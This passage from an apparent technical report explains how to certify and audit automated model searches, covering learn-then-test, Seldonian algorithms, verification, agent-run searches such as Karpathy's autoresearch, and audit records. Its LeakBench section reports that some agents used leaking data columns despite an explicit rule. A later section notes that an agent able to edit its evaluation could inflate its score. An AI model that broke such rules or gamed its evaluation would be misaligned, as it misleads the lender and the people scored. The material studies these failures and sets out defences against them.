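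The two methods are also more alike than the table suggests. In the clothing experiment, learn-then-test returned the accepted classifier with the lowest measured error. The classifier with the lowest error always has the smallest p-value, so on the same calibration data, learn-then-test either returns the same classifier as ordinary tuning or accepts nothing. To produce a difference of 50 points, it must have accepted nothing in at least half the runs.

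Similar reasoning applies to the scheduler. The configuration with the lowest measured delay broke the limit in 66% of runs, and learn-then-test may accept a bad configuration in at most about 20%. It should therefore have accepted no configuration in roughly 46% of runs or more. The monograph doesn't report how often this happened. These experiments support the guarantee, but they don't show that learn-then-test finds better configurations. It protects users mainly by approving none when the evidence is weak.

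### Algorithms that can return no solution

Seldonian algorithms make this refusal part of the definition. An algorithm $a$ takes a dataset $D$ and returns a model, and a function $g$ measures how far the model exceeds a limit, such as its minority error minus 20%. The algorithm is Seldonian if

$$P\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If the data don't provide enough evidence that a model meets the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as meeting it.

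*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that Seldonian algorithms could not exist in general without this option, because sometimes even a clever algorithm can't make up for a lack of data. The lender could then keep its current process, but the paper acknowledges that the approach may not suit applications that must have a new decision rule. The current process may also be unfair or inaccurate.

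An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the definition but be useless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore adds a second goal, consistency. If an acceptable and useful model exists, the chance of returning an acceptable model must approach 100% as the amount of data grows. Consistency concerns very large datasets, so the lender can't use it to judge whether 800 minority applicants are enough.

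The lender's search followed by learn-then-test fits the Seldonian definition if the software can return no model. The main practical difference is that a Seldonian algorithm certifies a model it produces itself, while learn-then-test needs only a finished model's predictions on fresh data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that a third party's algorithm has already trained. A lender that buys a scoring model can therefore use learn-then-test, and a lender that builds its own can use either method.

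### Proofs about worst-case inputs

Formal verification treats a trained neural network as a formula and checks a whole region of inputs at once. The user supplies the network, the region and a property that should hold throughout it. The software proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

For example, a tiny network might take one input $x$ between 0 and 2 and return $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The user wants a proof that the output is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 2. This doesn't settle the question, because bounding the terms separately doesn't account for their dependence on the same $x$.

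The software then splits the region in two. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second term is zero, so the output lies between 0 and 1. For $x$ from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the output is again at least 0. Together, the bounds on the two halves prove the property. Leading tools combine tighter versions of these bounds with repeated splitting. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow so fast that the software runs out of time.

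*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how verification tools performed on 3,373 main-track problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple baseline solved 46%.

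Many of the networks were small. Almost a third of the problems concerned classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, a plausible size for a loan model. Another 200 concerned two vision transformers that classify small photographs, each with at most 76,000 parameters. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it accounted for only 18 problems, some of which involved changing a single pixel. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are far beyond this range.

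A larger region of inputs also makes verification harder. One set of problems used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. For each classifier, the winning tool spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images, trying to prove that no small change to the pixels could make the answer wrong. The table shows four of the six classifiers. The permitted change is measured in brightness levels out of 255, and certified accuracy counts only images with a correct answer and a completed proof.

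| Images and network | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Widening the first network improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, partly because more of the proof attempts timed out. A search based only on ordinary accuracy would select the wide version. Across all six networks, the attempts that timed out alone used about 35 days of computing time.

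For the lender, a useful property is that a rise in income never lowers an applicant's score. Proving it means comparing two applications that pass through the same network. The competition's older problem format could not express such comparisons, but the version introduced in 2026 can, and a second track included 50 problems about this kind of property in collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. These tools check neural networks, but the lender's search may return a combination of decision trees. The lender would then need a different verifier, or a search space limited to models that have the property by design. The proof must also cover any preprocessing that uses income.

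The lender can combine proofs with learn-then-test. It could count a decision as an error if the decision is wrong or if the verifier can't prove that it would stay the same if the recorded income were off by 2%. The lender would then test the average of this stricter loss on its calibration data. With a limit of 100 seconds per applicant, checking 8,000 people could take nine days for one pipeline and five years for 200, so the lender would need a shortlist of pipelines.

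### What a certificate assumes

Learn-then-test and the usual Seldonian guarantees both assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from the population that the pipeline will serve. The lender's random split makes the calibration data resemble the training data, but it doesn't ensure that either resembles next year's applicants. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes in the population as an open problem for their whole framework, and the lender can detect such changes only by monitoring the pipeline after deployment.

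The assumption can fail on the first day, because the lender's file contains only people who received a loan, while the new pipeline will assess everyone who applies. Suppose the pipeline is wrong about 17% of people like those in the file and 40% of people whom the old process would have refused. If the second group makes up a fifth of applicants, the overall error is 21.6%, which breaks the limit even though the certificate was correct for the population it covered. The lender could collect the missing data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording whether they repay.

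The lender should also check that the applications are independent. If the 8,000 calibration applications came from 4,000 people who each applied twice with the same result, the lender would have only 4,000 independent cases, and the overall margin for 200 candidates would be 3.2 points instead of 2.3. The lender should keep all of a person's applications in the same part of the split and count people rather than applications.

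Formal verification doesn't depend on how common each input is, but it does require that real inputs fall inside the verified region, that the property expresses what people want, and that the verifier has no relevant bugs. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. The true numbers could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

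Rounding is another problem because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. An input very close to the limit can therefore break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The lender can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than it needs and by running the network on the same software and hardware it used for testing.

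## Checking a search run by a language-model agent

In the searches described so far, software chooses among options that people list, but a language-model agent can write its own. It reads the training code, edits it, runs it, looks at the result and repeats the process. The lender could give such an agent its training data and a page of instructions in the evening and have a new pipeline by morning.

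Some earlier safeguards depend on a fixed list of options. The lender could allow only models in which a rise in income never lowers a score, but an agent that can write any code can write a model without that property. The lender then has to check the property on the finished pipeline. The privacy bound for random stopping also no longer holds, because it assumes independent runs and an agent uses earlier results to plan each run.

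The objective also changes, because an agent has a score to improve but gets the rest of its task in prose, such as "reduce errors without treating the minority worse". That instruction doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or which columns will be available when someone applies for a loan. The agent fills in these details, possibly without anyone noticing how.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

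The best-known example appeared in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent the code for training a small language model on a single graphics processor. Three files matter:

- `train.py` contains the model and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
- `prepare.py` prepares the data and calculates the score. The agent must leave it alone.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English, which people write and revise.

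Every run trains a model for five minutes, so the agent can compare large and small models on equal terms. The score measures the model's prediction error on validation text in bits per byte, so lower is better. The agent keeps a change that improves the score and reverts one that doesn't. It completes about 100 runs a night.

VentureBeat reports that 126 runs in one night lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, those changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Because the gains carried over to a larger model, they are unlikely to be due to luck on the validation text.

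The evaluation has little protection beyond a written instruction. In his notes, Karpathy marks `prepare.py` "do not modify", but he also advises users to "disable all permissions", apparently meaning the coding tool's requests for approval.

### Whether this is just AutoML

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because an agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

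*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's task. The team extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file and compared nine methods, giving each 24 hours of training time and repeating each search three times. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) | Runs that ran out of memory |
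|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

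Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents fall short of the best classical methods. However, the stronger agent trailed TPE by only 0.0002, while repeated searches differed by about ten times as much, so the two were effectively tied. The classical methods also had more human help, because people had set the range for each hyperparameter. A hybrid method, in which the language model revised about 30% of the proposals, did best. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

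Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do more than adjust settings. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos, and the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results. But that figure shows which choices mattered, not that the agents chose well. The options also formed a grid of 108,000 combinations, which ordinary software could have searched. After 50 experiments the agents' best average precision was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The validation set had only about 150 videos, so this is weak evidence. (The paper also gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, which is hard to square with either figure.)

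For someone checking the result, the critics are right about the loop. It still selects candidates by a validation score, so it has the same selection effect and still misses anything the score doesn't measure. The search space is different, as Karpathy says, and this makes the result harder to check.

### How much agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents are speeding up AI research at the company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October 2026, agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

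Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

A failed task is usually easy to notice, but a pipeline that runs and scores well looks finished even if it relies on information that won't be available when it makes real predictions.

### Leakage in automated model building

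Suppose the lender's file has a column for late fees. Among past borrowers, 80% of those who defaulted had paid a late fee, compared with 5% of those who repaid. A pipeline that predicts default for anyone with a late fee is wrong about 8.75% of the validation applicants. It does equally well on the calibration data, because they contain the same column, so it could easily pass the certification test. But new applicants have no late fees yet, so the deployed pipeline approves all of them and is wrong about the quarter who default.

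*SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in pipelines written by two agent systems, AIDE and CatDB, which tended to reproduce mistakes from public code on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. The inspection was brief and not exhaustive, and most published benchmarks don't release the pipelines their agents wrote.

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, measured the problem directly. Each system had to build a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, choosing from columns that included some recorded too late to use. There were three sources of data:

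| Data | Admissions | Death rate | Time of prediction | Columns that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records from several hospitals | Simulated | About 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, from one US centre | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| MHFP, from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

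The study covered three types of system. The first was automated search without a language model, mainly forward selection, which keeps adding whichever column most improves the validation score. The second used language models to choose the columns and settings, with some models running locally and others on a company's servers. The third used agents that also wrote and ran code to explore the data.

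The next table shows how many runs on the synthetic data selected at least one leaking column. In the last condition, an automatic checker reported the problems to the agent and let it try again.

| System | Prediction time not stated | Told to predict at admission | Also warned of an audit | Checker's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 10 of 10 | – | – | – |
| Four local models, two prompts each | 8 of 8 | – | – | – |
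| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

These samples are small, and even 0 of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The raw records of the August runs no longer exist, and the Claude runs used a different interface. On both sets of real records, forward selection and a local code-writing agent also chose leaking columns.

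### How little the headline score reveals

The systems mostly optimised AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. On MIMIC-IV, leakage raised AUROC by 0.07 and AUPRC by 0.38. AUPRC depends on how many of the patients ranked at highest risk die. When deaths are rare, a model can rank most pairs of patients correctly even though most of the patients it flags survive. Leaking columns remove many of those false alarms, which raises AUPRC far more than AUROC.

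A reader who sees only the final score has nothing to compare it with. On the synthetic data, leaky and valid models all had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86, which doesn't look suspicious. Bao and colleagues could measure how much leakage inflated the scores only because they knew which columns leaked and refitted the same pipeline without them. On the Chinese records, removing those columns halved one agent's AUPRC from 0.28 to 0.14.

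Optimising AUPRC instead didn't help. Forward selection still chose every leaking column in all 10 runs.

### Five tests that software can run

LeakBench checks each submitted pipeline in five areas:

1. **Leakage.** No patient may appear in both the training and test data, and every column must be available at the time of prediction. These are two separate checks, which makes six in all.
2. **Calibration.** Predicted risks must match actual death rates closely enough. (This has nothing to do with the lender's calibration data.)
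3. **Separate sites.** The agent must report results for each hospital. On the Chinese records, the pooled AUROC was 0.925, but the worst hospital's was 0.866.
4. **Unfamiliar cases.** The model shouldn't issue risks for patients with diagnosis codes missing from its training data if it ranks such patients poorly. It can refer them to a person, but gets credit for this only if it still handles at least 80% of cases.
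5. **Net benefit.** Acting on the predictions must do more good than treating everyone or treating no one.

The fifth test uses a standard formula. If doctors act on any risk above $t$, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

With $t = 5\%$, 19 false alarms cancel out one true alarm. The model must beat both alternatives at every threshold from 2% to 10%.

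A pipeline with leakage fails, however well it does on the other checks. This matters because the local models passed four or five of the six checks and still leaked. Bao and colleagues give no overall score, since agents could then optimise that too. They chose the numerical limits themselves, and independent clinicians have not yet confirmed that the tests match expert judgement.

In the fourth test's simulated move to a new hospital, two otherwise valid models ranked patients with unfamiliar codes no better than chance. But in the 12 real hospitals, AUROC for such patients stayed between 0.84 and 0.96. An unfamiliar code is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model fails.

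### Is the objective or the agent to blame?

Forward selection can't misread an instruction or try to deceive anyone, yet it leaked in every run. So a score that rewards leakage and a table with leaking columns are enough to cause the problem. In the first condition, the agents also had no information about when the prediction would be made, so whoever wrote the task is partly to blame for the result.

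An agent can nevertheless avoid leakage that its objective rewards. Claude confirmed that the leaking columns raised AUROC, then left them out because they would be unavailable at admission. Meaningful column names may help an agent do this. A local agent used leaking columns in three of five usable runs with the original names and in all five with meaningless or misleading names, though so few runs are weak evidence.

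The agent is more clearly at fault when it breaks an explicit rule, as DeepSeek V3 did in nine runs and GPT-4o in four. The two newer models that ran the same test never did. Bao and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to the models alone, because the interfaces and settings had also changed.

The lender's easiest remedy is to tell the agent that the pipeline must make its prediction on the day someone applies. Current agents seem to follow such a rule, at least on a synthetic task. Forward selection can't process written instructions, so the lender also needs checks that work with any search method.

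### Keeping the evaluation out of reach

An agent that can alter its evaluation can raise its score without improving the model, so the lender should run the evaluation where the agent has no write access. The agent submits a pipeline, and a separate program scores it and returns the result. That program should also hold the validation outcomes and the rule for splitting the data. After the search, the lender can compare the scoring code with a copy saved before the search began and rescore the selected pipeline with that copy.

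### Recording where each column comes from

The lender needs a list of every original column, its source and the date on which its value becomes known. LeakBench gives a column $A = 1$ if it is available at the time of prediction and $A = 0$ if not. A column that the agent builds from others is available only if all of its sources are:

$$A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_j$$

A ratio of debt to income would pass, but an "account health" score that includes late fees would fail, as would any new column with no stated source.

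Blocking columns with suspicious names is much weaker than checking their sources. In LeakBench, a name filter caught the leak in all 10 runs with the original names and in none after the researchers renamed the columns. The check on sources caught it every time. Software could then drop the offending columns and refit the model without a language model, and this worked about as well as letting an agent make the repair. The source check needs no list of forbidden columns, which Bao and colleagues count as an advantage, but someone still has to date every original column, and that is much the same work as making the list.

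If an agent makes the repair, it needs to know the rule. In a small test with three runs per condition, an agent never fixed the leak when told only that it had failed, but fixed it in every run after reading the general principle.

The check on sources also relies on what the agent declares, and it misses leaks inside preprocessing, such as scaling incomes by an average that includes test applicants. The lender should therefore trace sources from the code that ran. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that labels data as training or test, follows them through the code and flags any test data that reach a training step. On 2,111 Kaggle notebooks, 93% of the tool's warnings were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many leaks it missed.

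### Limiting uses of the validation data

One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. A loop that keeps every improvement can spoil it faster than a search that picks one winner, because changes that scored well by chance accumulate.

Suppose an agent makes 20 edits, each reversing the lender's decision on a different group of 80 borderline applicants. If each applicant is equally likely to repay or default, none of the edits improves the pipeline, but about half will reduce the number of validation errors by luck. Keeping all of those lowers the measured error by about 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for keeping only the best one.

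The lender can set a maximum number of scores in advance and have the scoring program enforce it. The program can also report only improvements that meet a threshold. A threshold of 27 fewer errors, or about a third of a point, would let through fewer than one in 500 of these useless edits, but it would also reject smaller genuine improvements. The agent should never see results for individual validation applicants, because it could then write code to fit them.

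### Testing on data the agent never reached

Bao and colleagues split their patients into four groups, one each for training, validation, the checker and a final test. The checker needs its own group because an agent that responds to the checker's feedback can also fit the data behind that feedback. They run the final test once, after the agent has finished.

The lender's calibration data can serve as the final test if they stay on a system the agent cannot access. An agent with access to the lender's whole database could find the data while exploring it, even if its instructions never mention them.

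Keeping these applicants separate wouldn't expose the pipeline that relies on late fees, because the leak is in a column that both sets share. The lender must rebuild each calibration application as it stood on the day the person applied. The measured error would then rise from 8.75% to 25%, and the pipeline would fail. If the database has overwritten old values, such as a past income, the lender can't do this and would have to save new applications as they arrive, score them without acting on the results and wait to see which of the loans it makes are repaid.

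## Auditing a pipeline that someone else's search produced

An outside auditor's conclusions depend on what the pipeline's owner is willing to share. The lender could let the auditor submit applications and see the decisions, provide a copy of the selected pipeline, or provide both the pipeline and the full record of the search.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor who can only query the pipeline can still compare approval rates between groups. To measure error rates, the auditor also needs records of applicants with known outcomes that the search never used. To test the rule that a rise in income never lowers a score, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in income. If a fault affects one application in 1,000, 3,000 random queries have a 95% chance of hitting it, but they would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in a million.

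The auditor also can't tell from queries whether real customers get the same pipeline, because the lender could run the auditor's queries through a more compliant one. Having a copy of the pipeline largely solves this problem. The auditor calculates a fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compares it with the fingerprint of the deployed version. The auditor can also run verification software on the copy and read its preprocessing code, which would reveal a column of late fees or a dropped flag for missing incomes.

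The finished pipeline contains almost no information about how the lender chose it. An auditor needs the search record to find out whether the lender tried 20 configurations or 2,000, whether anyone used the calibration data during the search, and what the alternatives were.

| Question | Queries | Pipeline | Search record as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the minority's error within the limit? | Yes, with enough new cases | Yes, with enough new cases | Yes, with enough new cases |
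| Can a rise in income lower a score? | Can only find examples | Can sometimes prove it never happens | Same as with the pipeline |
| Do customers get the pipeline that passed? | No | Yes, by comparing fingerprints | Yes |
| Did the calibration data influence the choice? | No | No | Yes, if the record is complete |
| Were there equally accurate pipelines with smaller gaps? | No | Only by running a new search | Yes, among those tried |

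Sharing the record also weakens the privacy guarantee of a search that stops at random, which assumes that the other trials stay secret.

### What the search record must hold

Each item in the record answers a different question:

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Data versions, with a fingerprint of each file and a list of who was in each split | Did any calibration applicant influence the search? |
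| The search space, including options that people removed and when | Did the search miss a better pipeline, or did someone rule it out? |
| Every trial with its settings and scores, including crashes and early stops | How many chances did luck have, and what were the alternatives? |
| Random seeds and software versions | Can the auditor repeat a trial and get the same result? |
| The stopping rule, written before the search | Did the search use up its budget, or did someone stop it at a flattering result? |
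| The reason for the final choice, with a name and date | Did the lender apply a rule it had already set, or find a reason afterwards? |

The record should also contain each trial's prediction for every validation applicant. An auditor can then calculate measures that the lender never considered, such as the error for minority women. For 200 trials on 8,000 applicants, the 1.6 million predictions take up only about 6 megabytes at four bytes each.

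The record should explain the target as well as the pipeline. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an organisation has chosen its objective. They want auditors to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives those people considered and why any stand-in measure represents the real goal. Their main example is a healthcare algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. A measure closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

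Seeds let an auditor rerun trials to test whether the record is genuine. If someone altered 20 of the 200 trials, rerunning 20 at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one altered trial. Some hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a result, so the auditor has to allow a small tolerance. A search that stops after a fixed time is hard to repeat in full, because a faster computer completes more trials.

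Omissions are harder to catch than alterations. The lender could run three searches and hand over the record of only one. If the separate program that scores each pipeline also writes the log, nobody can score a trial without leaving an entry. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, and the lender can deposit the latest fingerprint with a third party to make any later change to the log detectable. These measures don't reveal a search that someone ran on a private copy of the data. The auditor can compare the log with computing bills, but a small search on a laptop would not appear on them.

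### Choosing the pipeline that looks fairest

A search usually produces many configurations with nearly equal accuracy, so a developer can pick the one that scores best on the measure an auditor will check.

One way is for the developer to report only a configuration that passes by chance. Suppose 40 of the lender's configurations are about equally accurate, and all have true approval rates of 75% for the majority and 67% for the minority. The auditor accepts a measured gap of up to five percentage points on the lender's 8,000 validation applicants. The measured gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so each configuration has about a 4% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 40 passes is 82% if the measurements are independent and about 24% if they have a correlation of 0.75.

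The other way is to exploit the choice of measure, which works even with unlimited data. In the next table, three quarters of each group would repay, and all three configurations approve 76% of the majority group.

| Configuration | Overall error | Gap in approval rates | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.35% | 11.5 points | 19.5% |
| 65 | 16.35% | 2.0 points | 18.0% |
| 173 | 16.35% | 0 points | 36.0% |

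If the audit covers only approval rates, configuration 173 looks perfect. It approves the right number of minority applicants but often the wrong ones, refusing 140 who would repay and approving 148 who would default. Its overall error stays the same because it makes fewer mistakes about the majority. Configuration 65 is almost as good on the audited measure and makes half as many mistakes about the minority.

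With the full record, an auditor can look for both kinds of selection:

1. List every finished trial whose overall error is within, say, half a point of the best.
2. Calculate the audited measure and several others for each, using the saved predictions.
3. Find the selected pipeline's rank on each measure. A pipeline that comes first on the audited measure and near the bottom on the others needs an explanation.
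4. Check whether the lender chose the measure and the limit before or after it saw the scores.
5. Measure the selected pipeline again on new applicants. In the first example, the gap would return to about eight points.

A high rank on the audited measure does not prove manipulation, because an honest fairness-aware search also favors a small gap. In an honest search, the developers state the measure in advance and report a result from data they did not use to select the pipeline. An honest search with a badly chosen measure could still select configuration 173, so the auditor should compare the measures in any case.

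### Reading a search

Two hundred rows of settings and scores are hard to interpret by eye. Several tools summarise them, and most first fit a surrogate model that predicts the score $c$ of any configuration from its hyperparameters $\theta$, as Bayesian optimisation does.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits the surrogate into an average, an effect for each hyperparameter and an effect for each combination:

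$$c(\theta) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i(\theta_i) + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(\theta_i, \theta_j) + \dots$$

The share of the total variance that comes from each term measures how much that hyperparameter or combination matters. Suppose the lender's surrogate predicts these minority error rates, averaged over all other settings:

| | Fill gaps with the median | Fill gaps with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow trees | 17% | 18% |
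| Deep trees | 19% | 26% |

The average error is 20%. Shallow trees average 17.5% and deep ones 22.5%, so depth moves the error 2.5 points either way, which is a variance of $2.5^2 = 6.25$. The method of filling gaps moves it 2 points either way, a variance of 4. Together, these two effects predict an error of 24.5% for deep trees with gaps filled by the average, which is 1.5 points too low. The predictions for the other three combinations are also off by 1.5 points, so the interaction has a variance of 2.25. Of the total variance of 12.5, depth accounts for 50%, the filling method for 32% and their interaction for 18%.

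A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted score changes with one hyperparameter, averaged over $n$ settings of the others:

$$\text{PD}(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c\left(\theta_i,\ \theta_{-i}^{(k)}\right)$$

In the example, the plot for the filling method rises from 18% for the median to 22% for the average. Using the average adds one point with shallow trees and seven with deep ones, but an auditor who saw only this plot might think it always adds four. Drawing a separate line for each depth shows the difference.

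Shapley-based methods, such as the HyperSHAP method mentioned earlier, can explain one configuration by dividing the difference in performance between it and a baseline among its settings. Deep trees with missing values filled by the mean have an error nine points higher than shallow trees with the median. Changing the depth adds two points if done first and eight if done second, so depth's share is the average, five points. Changing the filling method adds one point if done first and seven if done second, so its share is four. The shares always add up to the full difference, but they depend on the baseline, so an auditor should ask who chose it.

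All three methods can mislead where the search tried few configurations. A search for low error soon avoids deep trees combined with filling in the average, or may never try them, so the surrogate has to extrapolate. If it adds the two separate effects to the baseline, it predicts 17 + 1 + 2 = 20% instead of 26%. Depth then appears to account for 80% of the variance, the filling method for 20% and the interaction for none, so the analysis misses the combination that harms the minority most.

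A plot based on a surrogate model may be unreliable where few trials were finished, so the auditor can check how many finished trials support each part of the plot and ask for more where there are few. The auditor can also check the surrogate by having a small random sample of configurations trained in full. The analysis should be repeated for each constraint, because a nine-point rise in error for a minority group that makes up a tenth of the data would raise the overall error by only 0.9 points.

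### Proving fairness without revealing the model

The lender may refuse to share its pipeline because competitors could copy it or applicants could learn to game it. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For a fairness limit, it can work as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a code that hides the pipeline but prevents the lender from swapping it later.
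2. The auditor and the lender agree on a set of applicants, a measure and a limit.
3. The lender runs the committed pipeline on those applicants and produces a proof that the gap is within the limit.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof. It learns that the statement holds, but nothing else about the pipeline.
5. When a customer applies, the lender can prove that the same committed pipeline made the decision.

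The fifth step gives customers protection that ordinary queries can't, because it prevents the lender from showing the auditor one pipeline and using another.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the proof has to cover the arithmetic behind every prediction. A small neural network with 4,000 parameters needs roughly 4,000 multiplications per applicant, or 32 million for 8,000 applicants. If the proof software handles a million multiplications a second, this takes about half a minute, compared with a fraction of a second for the predictions alone. At the same speed, a network with a billion parameters would take about 93 days. Operations other than addition and multiplication, such as the comparisons in decision trees, often take longer to prove. The proof must also cover the preprocessing, or the lender could change the applications before they reach the model.

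A correct proof can still support a misleading claim. The lender could prove that configuration 173 has no gap in approval rates without revealing its 36% error rate on the minority group. The auditor should therefore ask for a proof about every measure that matters. If the lender also chooses the applicants, it can pick a favourable sample, so the auditor should supply them after the lender has published its commitment.

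In principle, a proof could cover the search as well. Suppose training goes through 24,000 applications 20 times and needs three times as much arithmetic per application as a prediction. One training run would need about 5.8 billion multiplications, or 96 minutes of proving, and proving 200 runs would take 13 days. That is feasible for a very small network, but the proof would show only that the lender followed its stated procedure on the data it committed to. The lender could have run another search first to find out which procedure gives the result it wants.

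### How people trust and work around AutoML

Auditors also need to know what people did outside the software. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work, in fields including healthcare, finance and technology. The participants complained that the tools were hard to adapt, hard to understand and risky for private data, and they found ways around all three problems:

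- Four built their own knowledge of the field into the process, and three built internal AutoML tools.
- Three checked the results by hand.
- Six made their own charts, and two tracked the search as it ran.

Some of these habits are good practice, but they can leave gaps in the record. One participant described watching the training, validation and test curves during training. If anyone changes the search because of the test curve, the test data have influenced the choice of pipeline, and the software's log may not record this. The lender should ask its staff to record manual checks and changes alongside the automatic log.

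Studies reviewed by Sun and colleagues found that data scientists trusted automatically built models less than their own, largely because they couldn't see how the system had produced them. Showing performance measures or visualising the search increased trust. In another study, users went back to building models by hand when they thought the risk was high. These results provide little evidence about whether people trust the right pipelines. For example, a clear chart of configuration 173's equal approval rates could increase trust whether or not that trust was warranted.

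Narayanan's (2025) thesis on hiring, *Designing for Ethical AI*, examined eight AutoML tools, four with a graphical interface and four used through code, including AutoGluon and H2O. Narayanan tested the models they built on hiring data and tried the interfaces as a business user without technical training might. Few tools warned users about bias, and most gave them little control over fairness settings. Very few had dashboards that compared groups, and the code-based tools often left users to calculate fairness with other software. Users' actions to improve fairness often couldn't be traced afterwards, so an auditor would be missing part of the search record.

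The walkthroughs used simulated users, so they identify missing features but don't show what a real recruiter would do. The thesis also says some leading platforms are already adding bias detection and audit trails, so the gaps may be closing.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on auditing automated decisions in the European Union, New York City or California explicitly requires developers to keep a full search record, although EU law comes closest.

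The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used for credit assessment and employment. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as these, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

The required technical documentation, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, includes:

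- the steps taken to develop the system;
- the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- what the system optimises, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements;
- where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned them;
- the validation and testing procedures, with dated and signed test reports and test logs.

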